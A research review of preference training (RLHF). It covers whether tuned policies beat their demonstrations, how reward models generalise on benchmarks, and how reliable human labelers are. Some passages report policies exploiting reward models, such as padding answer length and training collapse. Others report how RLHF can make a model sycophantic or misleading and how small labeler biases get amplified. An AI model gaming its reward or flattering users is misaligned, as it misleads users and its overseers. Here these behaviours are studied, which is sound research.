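In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested directly whether a policy can surpass its demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, starts with a small set of poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train a neural network that gives each moment of play a reward, so that clips from higher-ranked demonstrations have larger total rewards. It then uses PPO to train a new policy on this reward.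 If the demonstrations improve because a robot runs faster, the network may learn to reward speed, and the policy can then run faster than the robot did in any demonstration.

For each of eight Atari games, the researchers took 12 demonstrations from partly trained PPO players and ranked them by true score. They hid the score from the reward network. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games:

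| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration in an earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 19,844 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 79 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 803 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 99,320 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 0 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 99,450 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 101,120 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | not tested |

The T-REX scores are averages over 30 games for the best of three training runs, which somewhat overstates the method's performance. The last column comes from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, whose demonstrations were on average 38 times better. T-REX would have beaten those demonstrations only in Breakout, so surpassing a demonstrator evidently depends a great deal on how good the demonstrator is. The 2018 study's method, which combined demonstrations with 3,400 comparisons, surpassed its best demonstration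 in three of nine games.

Results on simulated robots varied in the same way. A two-legged runner covered 46.9 units of distance, compared with 12.5 in its best demonstration. A hopping robot covered 15.8, compared with 8.0 in its best demonstration and 15.9 for a policy trained on the true reward. But a four-legged robot covered only 7.3, compared with 54.6 in its best demonstration. For that robot, the learned reward correlated only weakly with the true reward beyond the range of the demonstrations.

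A policy can outscore its demonstrations even when its reward model generalises poorly. In Q\*bert, the learned reward extrapolated poorly, yet T-REX scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. PPO had found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that no demonstration contained.

Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX on demonstrations from novice human players, still ranked by true score. It beat the best of these players in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Ms Pacman or Montezuma's Revenge, which require finding a way through a maze. In another test, crowdworkers watched videos of the PPO players' demonstrations and ranked them. The majority choice matched the true scores in 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It failed in Enduro, where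 the labels were least accurate.

### Summaries of Reddit posts and news articles

In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, the demonstrations were summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. Labellers from a freelancing site and two labelling companies compared them with model summaries, judging how well each would inform someone who could not read the post. They preferred summaries from the tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model about 70% of the time. On a seven-point scale, they gave its summaries the top score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human ones.

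The tuned policies wrote longer summaries than people did, and longer summaries can cover more. To adjust for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts labelers' choices from the identity of the two writers and the logarithm of the ratio of their summaries' lengths. With that logarithm set to zero, which represents equal lengths, the larger policy's estimated win rate against people was still about 65%, so length accounts for only a small part of its lead.

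However, this comparison sets a low standard. The Reddit users wrote for their own readers, not to meet the labelers' criteria, and nobody paid them or checked their work. The researchers had already removed summaries shorter than 24 tokens, which their reward model later scored lower on average, but the rest were still casual writing.

Their tests on news articles show how much the choice of reference matters. The CNN/Daily Mail dataset uses the "highlights" from news sites as reference summaries. On a seven-point scale, labelers gave these an average of 5.54 and gave an article's first three sentences 6.23. The copied sentences still scored slightly higher (5.68) after an adjustment for length. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labelers strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, often because they were written for readers who had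 seen the headline, and in 10 they contained information that wasn't in the article.

T5, a model trained to imitate these highlights, scored 5.92 at almost the same average length, so it surpassed its references without preference training. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy that Stiennon and colleagues tuned on Reddit comparisons scored 5.25, below the highlights, but its summaries were little more than half as long and it had never trained on news. If the references are weak enough, beating them is little evidence of how a model was trained.

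### Answers researched on the web

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) set a fairer test by giving people and GPT-3 the same text-based web browser and the same task of researching a question and writing an answer with references. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. The researchers trained the model to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons of model answers and fitted the reward model to about 16,000 of them.

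The best WebGPT system applied best-of-64 to the imitation-trained, 175-billion-parameter model. Labelers preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The demonstrators and labelers worked from very similar criteria. The model's and demonstrators' answers both came with references that labelers could check, and their similar style made it harder to tell who had written which.

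Labelers preferred the best-of-64 answers to the demonstrations 56% of the time, far below the 98% that the idealised calculation gives for perfect imitation and selection. Noisy judgments, an imperfect reward model and losses in imitation could all contribute to the gap. The losses in imitation were probably large. Labelers preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these two win rates imply that the imitation-trained model would beat the demonstrators only about 37% of the time.

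The same arithmetic applies to the policy that Nakano and colleagues trained with PPO against the same reward model. Labelers preferred it to the imitator 58% of the time, which implies a win rate of about 45% against the demonstrators. It would therefore have fallen short of the demonstrators, whom best-of-64 surpassed. These estimates are rough because they combine separate evaluations and assume that one number per system explains every comparison. The researchers suggest that best-of-64 benefits from more computation per answer, and from the chance to visit many more websites and judge afterwards which visits were useful.

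Nakano and colleagues also compared the best-of-64 answers with the forum's highest-voted answers. They removed the citations and hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed criteria. These contractors preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. The researchers consider this result less meaningful than the 56%, because many questions on the forum receive only a few low-effort answers and because contractors can't easily check facts without references.

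On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that people with common misconceptions answer wrongly, the same system gave answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. This was below human performance, so the system's advantage over its demonstrators on the questions used in training did not extend to questions chosen to be misleading.

Ouyang and colleagues report InstructGPT's gains over other models, including the one trained only on demonstrations. These gains show that preference training improved on imitation, but not that InstructGPT's answers were better than those its labelers had written.

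*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) compared an InstructGPT model with people on summarisation. Evaluators preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones only 35% of the time, plus or minus about 5 points. For GPT-3 without InstructGPT's tuning, the figure was 19%. The paper's own method had a model revise its summaries using written human criticism, kept the best of several revisions, and then trained on those. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 51% of the time, roughly level with people. General preference training evidently did not guarantee human-level summaries in 2022, even though a policy trained specifically on comparisons of summaries had beaten Reddit users two years earlier.

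### Imitation that surpasses individuals

T5's win over the news highlights raises the possibility that imitation alone can surpass people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this can happen. In their setting, several experts each assign probabilities to the possible answers, and the training data contain equal shares of their choices. With unlimited data, the ideal imitator reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best expert's.

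That changes if the model favours its most likely answers, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature 1 the model samples in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the likeliest option, which amounts to taking the experts' most common choice. Suppose a chess position has seven legal moves, and every player chooses the best one 40% of the time and each of the other six 10% of the time. An imitator at temperature 1 also plays the best move 40% of the time, but near 0 it almost always plays that move and so surpasses every player it learned from.

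Voting removes only errors that people don't share. If 60% of players make the same mistake in some position, the imitator at low temperature always makes it too. Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature is enough to surpass a single expert who makes mistakes at random, or several experts who are each reliable in different positions and guess in the others.

They tested the theory by training three small transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on human games from the chess site Lichess. The training data contained only the text of the moves, without board positions or player ratings. One model trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength.

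At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models both reached a rating of about 1500, well above the best players in their data. The third did not surpass its data. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of diversity in the games, which means fewer errors cancel out. They found that most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions, where a weak player might lose the game with one blunder.

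Many players choose the same move in a common position, but two people almost never write the same long answer, so any vote in language takes place word by word. The Reddit summaries offer a direct check on whether this is enough. Stiennon and colleagues sampled from all their models at temperature 0, which they had found to work best, yet the imitation-trained model's summaries still lost to the human ones in more than half of comparisons. On that task, averaging out errors was not enough to surpass even the average demonstration. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that a less noisy imitator might beat its demonstrators, but the 37% estimate suggests that theirs did not.

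### Which explanations the tests rule out

A tuned model's win over demonstrations could have several causes besides successful preference training. The demonstrators may have been weak or hurried. The pretrained model may already have been better than they were. The judges may share the biases of the labelers whose comparisons trained the reward model. Or imitation may have surpassed individuals by averaging out their errors. No single test excludes all four:

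| Comparison | Weak demonstrators? | Pretrained model already better? | Judges share labelers' biases? | Imitation averages out errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, Atari | Not excluded: weak by design | Excluded: no pretrained model | Excluded: the game score decides | Mostly excluded: imitators did worse than the average demonstration |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Not excluded: casual writers | Partly excluded | Partly excluded | Excluded: the imitator lost to the references |
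| Nakano and colleagues, own demonstrators | Partly excluded: similar criteria and effort | Mostly excluded: GPT-3 could not use the browser untrained | Not excluded: same labeling procedure | Probably excluded: estimated win rate of 37% |
| Nakano and colleagues, top Reddit answers | Not excluded: some low-effort answers | Not tested | Mostly excluded: new judges, minimal instructions | Not tested |

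Both WebGPT comparisons have a weakness. When the model was compared with its careful demonstrators, the judges applied the training criteria. The other comparison used independent judges, but they compared the model with whatever answers Reddit users had posted. Having the independent judges compare the model with its own demonstrators would have addressed both weaknesses.

Shared bias is a particular concern for the Reddit summaries because more than 40% of the comparisons used to train the final reward model compared a user's own summary with a model's. The policy thus learned from labelers' opinions of the demonstrations it later had to beat. If labelers gave too much weight to some flaw in those summaries, the policy could win by avoiding it. As a partial check, the researchers did some of the comparisons themselves. On the main evaluation, labelers agreed with the researchers 73% of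 the time, and with each other equally often. This makes a bias peculiar to the labelers less likely, but the researchers wrote the instructions and could share any bias in them.

The role of pretraining is harder to determine. Imitating mediocre writers can make a capable pretrained model worse, and preference training may then do little more than reverse that loss. GPT-3's 19% win rate against human-written summaries suggests that pretrained models of the time were not better than people when just given the task. Current pretrained models are much stronger, so a modern test would need to include a pretrained model with a good prompt and no demonstrations, as well as an imitator sampled at low temperature.

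Finally, a policy can beat its demonstrations and still fall short of the best ones that the money spent on comparisons could have bought. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of labeler hours on comparisons. They acknowledge that a fair test against imitation would have required spending similar labeler time on writing high-quality summaries, which they considered prohibitively expensive. Their results therefore don't show how much of the policy's lead would have remained if the model had first learned from careful, trained writers.

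## Tests of reward models on new prompts and new responses

Comparing a tuned policy's answers with demonstrations tests generalisation only indirectly. A more direct test is to give a reward model unfamiliar prompts and answers and check how it ranks them. The material can be unfamiliar in three ways:

- New prompts ask for things that the prompts in the comparison data did not.
- Answers from other models have styles and mistakes that the reward model may not have met in training.
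- Answers from the policy being trained change as training goes on.

A benchmark with a fixed set of answers can't include the answers a trained policy would write, because those depend on the reward model used to train it.

### Benchmarks with fixed answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots. Most of the answers come from 20 language models. In five of the six categories, the reward model has to score one good answer above three flawed ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. These categories cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The sixth category uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model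 should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions. Of the next 20 models, 15 scored 50% or less on precise instructions.

Leading models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format, because a model must now rank the good answer above three others instead of one. A model that ranks 93% of pairs correctly would do this only 80% of the time if its errors were independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 79.5% with the standard scoring, but 90.1% when *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a version of the benchmark made of pairs.

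RewardBench 2 changes both the prompts and the models that write the answers, so it can't show which change causes an error. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) comes closer to separating the two by keeping the answers fixed and changing the prompt. For each of 1,097 questions, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. The models then wrote four new prompts, each of which suits one answer best. In an example about armed robbery, a terse, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

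Each answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model that ignored the prompt and always preferred the same style would score 50% on pairs and 25% on choosing among four. The best of the 24 configurations on pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, averaged 69.97% and chose the right answer among four 49.16% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a general language model instructed to rank the answers, had the highest score on choosing among four, at 49.27%. Current reward models therefore respond to preferences stated in the prompt, but they often give a high score to a style the user didn't ask for.

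Each prompt also comes in three wordings. The Skywork model ranked the four answers in the same order under all three wordings 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B. Consistency matters little without accuracy, since a reward model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent. Two models trained with DPO were about as consistent as the Skywork model, at 56% and 59%, but ranked only about 55% of pairs correctly. The scores may understate what reward models can do, because a careful reader might disagree with some of the labels. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and people inspected only a fifth of the questions.

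### Prompts on which reward models disagree

In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cases that best distinguish reward models. They rewrote prompts from six benchmarks to make them more complex, sampled 1,000 of these, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored the answers. For every two reward models, the researchers picked the ten pairs of answers on which the two models' preferences differed most, which gave 450 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which answer was better. On a sample of 200 pairs, it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

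When two reward models prefer different answers, the judge can agree with only one of them. Average agreement is therefore about 50%, however good or bad the reward models are. Seven of the ten also appear in RewardBench 2's list of top models:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 (chance 25%) | Agreement with the judge on disputed pairs (average 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 24.9% |
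| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 37.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8% | 91.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 26.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9% | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 44.1% |

The model that leads RewardBench 2 came last on the disputed pairs. Across these seven models, the rank correlation between the two tests is −0.32. Seven models are too few to show that the true correlation is negative, but the result gives no evidence that models that do well on one test also do well on the other.

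The 24.9% covers only cases where this reward model's preferences differed sharply from another reward model's. The other model was right in about three-quarters of those cases, but this does not mean that this reward model is usually wrong. Part of the result may come from how Luo and colleagues put the reward models on a common scale. They rescaled each model's scores so that its lowest became 0 and its highest became 1, so a few extreme scores can affect which pairs count as large disagreements.

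Like optimisation, searching for disagreements between reward models can find answers that one of them overrates, since a reward model that scores an answer far higher than another does may be overrating it. But the answers came from models that had not been trained against these reward models, so this test also covers only new prompts and other models' answers.

### Training a policy on the reward model

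Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, describe training Nvidia's reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They fitted a 72-billion-parameter reward model to 82,000 comparisons and trained the policies against it using GRPO without a KL penalty. Training often became unstable or collapsed when they used prompts from outside the reward model's data, so they used only prompts from those data. They also excluded prompts on mathematics and competitive programming. In early experiments, including the mathematics prompts had lowered the score on AIME25, the 2025 problems of an American mathematics competition, by 2%. These observations come from development rather than controlled experiments, but they are direct evidence that new prompts can undermine training.

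Wang, Lee and colleagues also compared reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters by using each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The prompts came from the reward model's own data, so this comparison mostly tests the reward models on the policy's new answers. The largest reward model produced the best policy on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests where a language model judges the answers. With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its reward partly by writing longer answers, and its Arena-Hard score fell substantially after an adjustment for style. With the 72B reward model, answer length was much more stable, and the policy scored about 3% higher on AIME25 than it did with the 7B reward model.

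Training against the 7B reward model was stable for only 350 steps at first. Averaging the loss over each answer before averaging over answers, and squeezing the rewards between −1 and 1, extended this to 950 steps. Training against the 72B reward model was stable without these changes or the KL penalty.

Even the largest reward model generalised badly to strict instructions, such as a word limit. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers obey such instructions. After RLHF, one of the 8B models rose from 70.0 to 90.1 on Arena-Hard but fell from 70.8 to 50.1 on IFEval. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute the fall to prompts that resembled IFEval's and to a reward model that favoured qualities people like even when those qualities conflict with strict instructions. Reward models' low scores on precise instructions in RewardBench 2 suggest that this weakness is common. Later training with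 rewards from a program more than reversed the fall, and the finished model scored 90.2 on IFEval.

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon put RLHF last, after training on mathematics, code and tool use, to give the policy less time to exploit an unreliable reward. RLHF raised their model's creative-writing score on a newer version of Arena-Hard from 38.6 to 53.0. Nvidia put RLHF first because it made answers less verbose and repetitive, which helped the later stages. The two companies used different models and data, so their results don't show which order is better.

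### Transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks

The 8B model that lost 20 points on IFEval also gained 11 on a coding benchmark during RLHF, although the RLHF prompts contained no programming problems. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of transfer in a controlled experiment in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model without further tuning, and changed only the source of the prompts and the reward between runs. Each run used 5,000 prompts and the same version of PPO. The reward came either from a verifier, which checks the final answer against a known solution, or from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which was not given the solution.

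| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME, 2024–2026 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, mostly scientific | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
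| Web questions, mostly scientific | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of prompts and reward made a large difference on the two chat benchmarks but little on mathematics and code, except that training with the verifier gave somewhat better results on the hard AIME problems. Verifier training left AlpacaEval scores at 30 to 35, about the same as the score of an earlier model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many verifiable prompts. With the reward model, the score rose as the prompts became more open-ended.

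The mathematics results are weaker evidence for the reward model than they seem. Training on mathematics problems improved coding by 24 points, as much as training on chat did, so most of that gain evidently didn't depend on a reward suited to the task. Reinforcement learning may mainly have taught the base model to use abilities it already had. However, Yin and colleagues found that the improvement on MATH500 came from fewer reasoning errors, not tidier formatting, and they suggest that a good reward model may encode some aspects of correctness.

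This is compatible with Nvidia's finding that scoring mathematics with a reward model does harm, because a rough signal can help a weak policy and still mislead a strong one. Nvidia's policies solved more than 70% of the AIME25 problems before RLHF, whereas the base model in this experiment solved about 8% of AIME problems. Nvidia also trained for about 800 steps, compared with 60 iterations here, which gave its policies more time to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

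The chat results have a different weakness, because the judge on both benchmarks was another language model, which may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. Longer answers don't explain chat training's lead over mathematics training with a verifier, which was still 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for length and formatting.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

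Developers use benchmarks to choose reward models, so they need to know whether a higher score leads to a better policy. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate strongly with results from best-of-N and are also a helpful guide for PPO. Best-of-N closely resembles the benchmark, since in both the reward model chooses among answers that have not been optimised against it. PPO is harder to predict because the policy's answers change during training. Reward models built from a different model family than the policy could also produce much worse policies than expected from their benchmark scores.

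Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, give the benchmarks some further support. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on GPT-4o's corrections and scores instead of only its choice between two answers. This raised accuracy on the original RewardBench from 70.3% to 79.5%, and they report that the method also led to better policies.

Among good reward models, the score is a poorer guide. Wang, Lee and colleagues found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but that the one with the highest score did not necessarily produce the best. Yin and colleagues repeated their chat training with two smaller Skywork reward models:

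| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | AlpacaEval 2 after training | Arena-Hard after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 54.0 | 80.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5% | 53.5 | 81.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 61.2 | 79.4 |

A lead of about nine points on RewardBench 2 brought a gain of seven or eight points on AlpacaEval but none on Arena-Hard. The 3B and 8B models were also the two worst on Luo and colleagues' disputed pairs, yet the policies trained with them both did well on the chat benchmarks. A reward model can evidently do poorly on the most disputed pairs and still be useful in a short training run.

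*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how three benchmarks of how well reward models follow individual preferences rank those models with how the models rank by their results in best-of-N and PPO. The rank correlations are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.26 for best-of-N, and 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37 for PPO. The paper's own benchmark has the highest correlation in both cases, but none of these figures is strong evidence. The comparison probably covered only six reward models, because all the correlations are multiples of 1/35, as rank correlations among six models must be. With so few models, a correlation below about 0.89 could easily arise by chance.

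Comparing only strong reward models also lowers the correlation between benchmark scores and policy quality. If the two are normally distributed and correlate at 0.8 across all reward models, they correlate at only 0.48 among the top tenth by benchmark score. This can reconcile the findings on both sides, since a benchmark may reliably exclude poor reward models but help little in choosing among the best.

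But Lai and colleagues found that reward models with nearly equal accuracy can produce very different policies. They studied generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment before choosing between two answers. On three benchmarks, RRM-32B had accuracies of 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%, and Qwen3-14B had 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%. They used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

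They attribute the collapse to what they call spurious correctness, in which a reward model picks the right answer for a bad reason. In their example, a user's presentation has gone badly, and the reward model picks the better, more sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. A benchmark counts this choice as correct, but training a policy with this reward model teaches it to add bullet points. By their measure, RRM-32B gave a bad reason for 37% to 62% of its correct choices, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B.

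Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons for this measure and judged whether other models' reasons matched them, so the measure may partly reflect similarity to Gemini. Two reward models are also too few to establish a cause, because they differ in size and training as well. Lai and colleagues provide better evidence from an intervention in which they trained one 8B reward model to choose the right answer and another to choose it for the right reason. The two differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy on each benchmark, but the second gave fewer bad reasons, and they report that training for reasons consistently led to better policies. Razin and colleagues' result on reward variance also helps explain why equally accurate reward models can train a policy differently.

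## Studies of what labelers' comparisons measure

A benchmark scores a reward model by its agreement with the labels, so it cannot detect mistakes in the labels. Studies of labelers test elicitation by looking for those mistakes. Errors that most labelers share matter most, because collecting more comparisons doesn't remove them.

### How often labels match other judgments

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, audited Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which many experiments on preference training use. They rated both answers in each pair with eight high-scoring public reward models and counted how many models rated the original labeler's choice higher.

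| Reward models that agree with the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

For more than a quarter of the pairs, at most three of the eight reward models agree with the label. Some of these labels are plainly mistakes. For example, when a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the labeler preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

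But a label can conflict with the reward models without being wrong. A committee of reward models that always identified the answer most labelers prefer would still contradict every label from the minority. If a share m of labelers is in the minority on a pair, two labelers disagree about it with probability 2m(1 − m). Coste and colleagues put agreement between labelers at 60 to 75%. At 75%, at least 15% of labels must come from the minority, and at 60%, at least 28% must. Even an infallible committee could therefore contradict a quarter of the labels, and real reward models can also share mistakes.

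To find out why labels and reward models disagreed, Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 of the pairs, 40 from each row of the table. These annotators could also mark both answers as good or both as bad. They agreed with an original label more often when more reward models supported it, so the committee's votes help predict human judgments. But the annotators' agreement with one another was only fair to moderate. They marked many of the harmlessness pairs "both bad", a judgment that neither the original labelers nor the reward models could give.

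The researchers then looked at the pairs where all eight reward models and most of the annotators opposed the original label. They classed 64% of these as clear labeling mistakes. Since the reward models unanimously opposed only 7.1% of labels, mistakes of this sort make up less than 5% of the dataset, though this estimate rests on a small sample. Other disagreements came from questions of taste, such as where to travel, or from different standards for what counts as helpful or harmful.

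### Labelers who contradict themselves

If one person rates the same answer twice and the ratings differ, differences in taste between people can't explain the gap. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses two datasets of such repeated ratings, made on a 100-point scale. Its evidence concerns ratings rather than comparisons because ordinary preference datasets rarely show a labeler the same answer twice.

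In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, when a labeler rated two near-identical exchanges, the scores differed by 15 points or more 20% of the time. One labeler scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The paper reports that the median labeler was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall 20% unless a few labelers who saw many repeats were far more consistent than the rest.

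In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The headline figure of 36% inconsistent ratings for similar prompts includes pairs in which one prompt really was more harmful. For the three pairs that differed only in wording, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 under one wording and 0 under another.

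Some inconsistency in labelers' choices is useful. If a labeler chooses A over B three times in four because A is slightly better, the Bradley-Terry model correctly represents this as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency doesn't indicate a weak preference when people have no opinion at all, for example about a greeting, or when they react to wording that a policy shouldn't learn from. They classified 44 cases in which a PRISM labeler had rated the same exchange inconsistently, and attributed 57% to the absence of any real preference and 32% to preferences formed on the spot. These percentages apply only to cases already known to be inconsistent, and the classification depends on the researchers' judgment of what people could reasonably have an opinion about.

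Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so giving all raters equal weight made prompts look less harmful than the consistent raters thought they were.

Removing raters at random would also flip some close majorities, so only the flips beyond that baseline are due to inconsistency. A rater who scores everything 100 is perfectly consistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from scores at the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters improves reward models.

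Consistency tests also miss labelers who consistently judge the wrong thing. A labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developers meant something closer to "useful in practice", will pass every repeat test. This is an example of the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues analysed.

### Small biases and large effects

People tend to approve flawed answers that are long or assertive, or that agree with them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a separate 2023 study for each tendency. For agreement, it cites *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma and colleagues. By Wen and colleagues' account, that study found that a language model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. But in its tests of whether people could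 be misled, the researchers had instructed the model to deceive them. For length, Wen and colleagues cite an experiment with a reward model trained on votes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. A policy trained on that reward model wrote longer answers of lower quality.

How much a bias matters depends on the optimisation as well as on the labelers. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one agrees with the user, and labelers choose that one 55% of the time. In a hundred comparisons, a 55–45 split is well within chance. With unlimited data, though, the learned reward contains this preference exactly, and the regularised optimum multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by (55/45)^(1/β):

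| β | Factor on the odds | Share of agreeable answers, if it was 50% in the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

A bias too small to notice in the labels can therefore dominate the trained policy. This calculation applies when the two answers don't differ in any other way. If labelers can see that the candid answer is better, the policy will still favor it, because the same exponent amplifies their preference for quality.

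The size of the length bias also varies. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation study, length explained little of the tuned policy's lead over human-written summaries, but it mattered more when Nvidia trained a policy against its smallest reward model.

### What labelers believe about the policy

A labeler who sees only part of a task may judge that part by what they expect the policy to do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. A labeler who overestimates the car's driving ability will prefer the cliff road, and the trained policy may then drive off the cliff.

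In their model, the labeler values each action by the total reward to expect if an imagined policy takes over afterwards. The ideal belief is the one whose comparisons lead to the best trained policy. This isn't always a belief that the policy will act perfectly, because limited data or a small network may put perfection out of reach. Suppose the labeler's estimate is off by δ for one action in one situation. The trained policy's expected total reward then falls short of the best achievable by at most

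δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the factor by which each further step into the future counts for less. A wrong choice costs at most δ each time the policy meets that situation, and the weights on all the steps sum to 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 100δ. The proof assumes that labelers compare single steps without noise and that training obeys every comparison.

The researchers tested the idea on a grid with a goal, two cliff squares and an agent that makes a fixed share of its moves at random. Simulated labelers compared routes using an assumed share of random moves, which could differ from the true share. The table gives the trained agent's average total reward.

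| Labeler assumes | Agent makes no random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random moves | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

Accurate beliefs worked best in three of the four columns, although the advantage at 30% was small. In the 10% column, labelers who assumed perfect control did better than those with accurate beliefs. The largest losses in this test came from underestimating a perfect agent.

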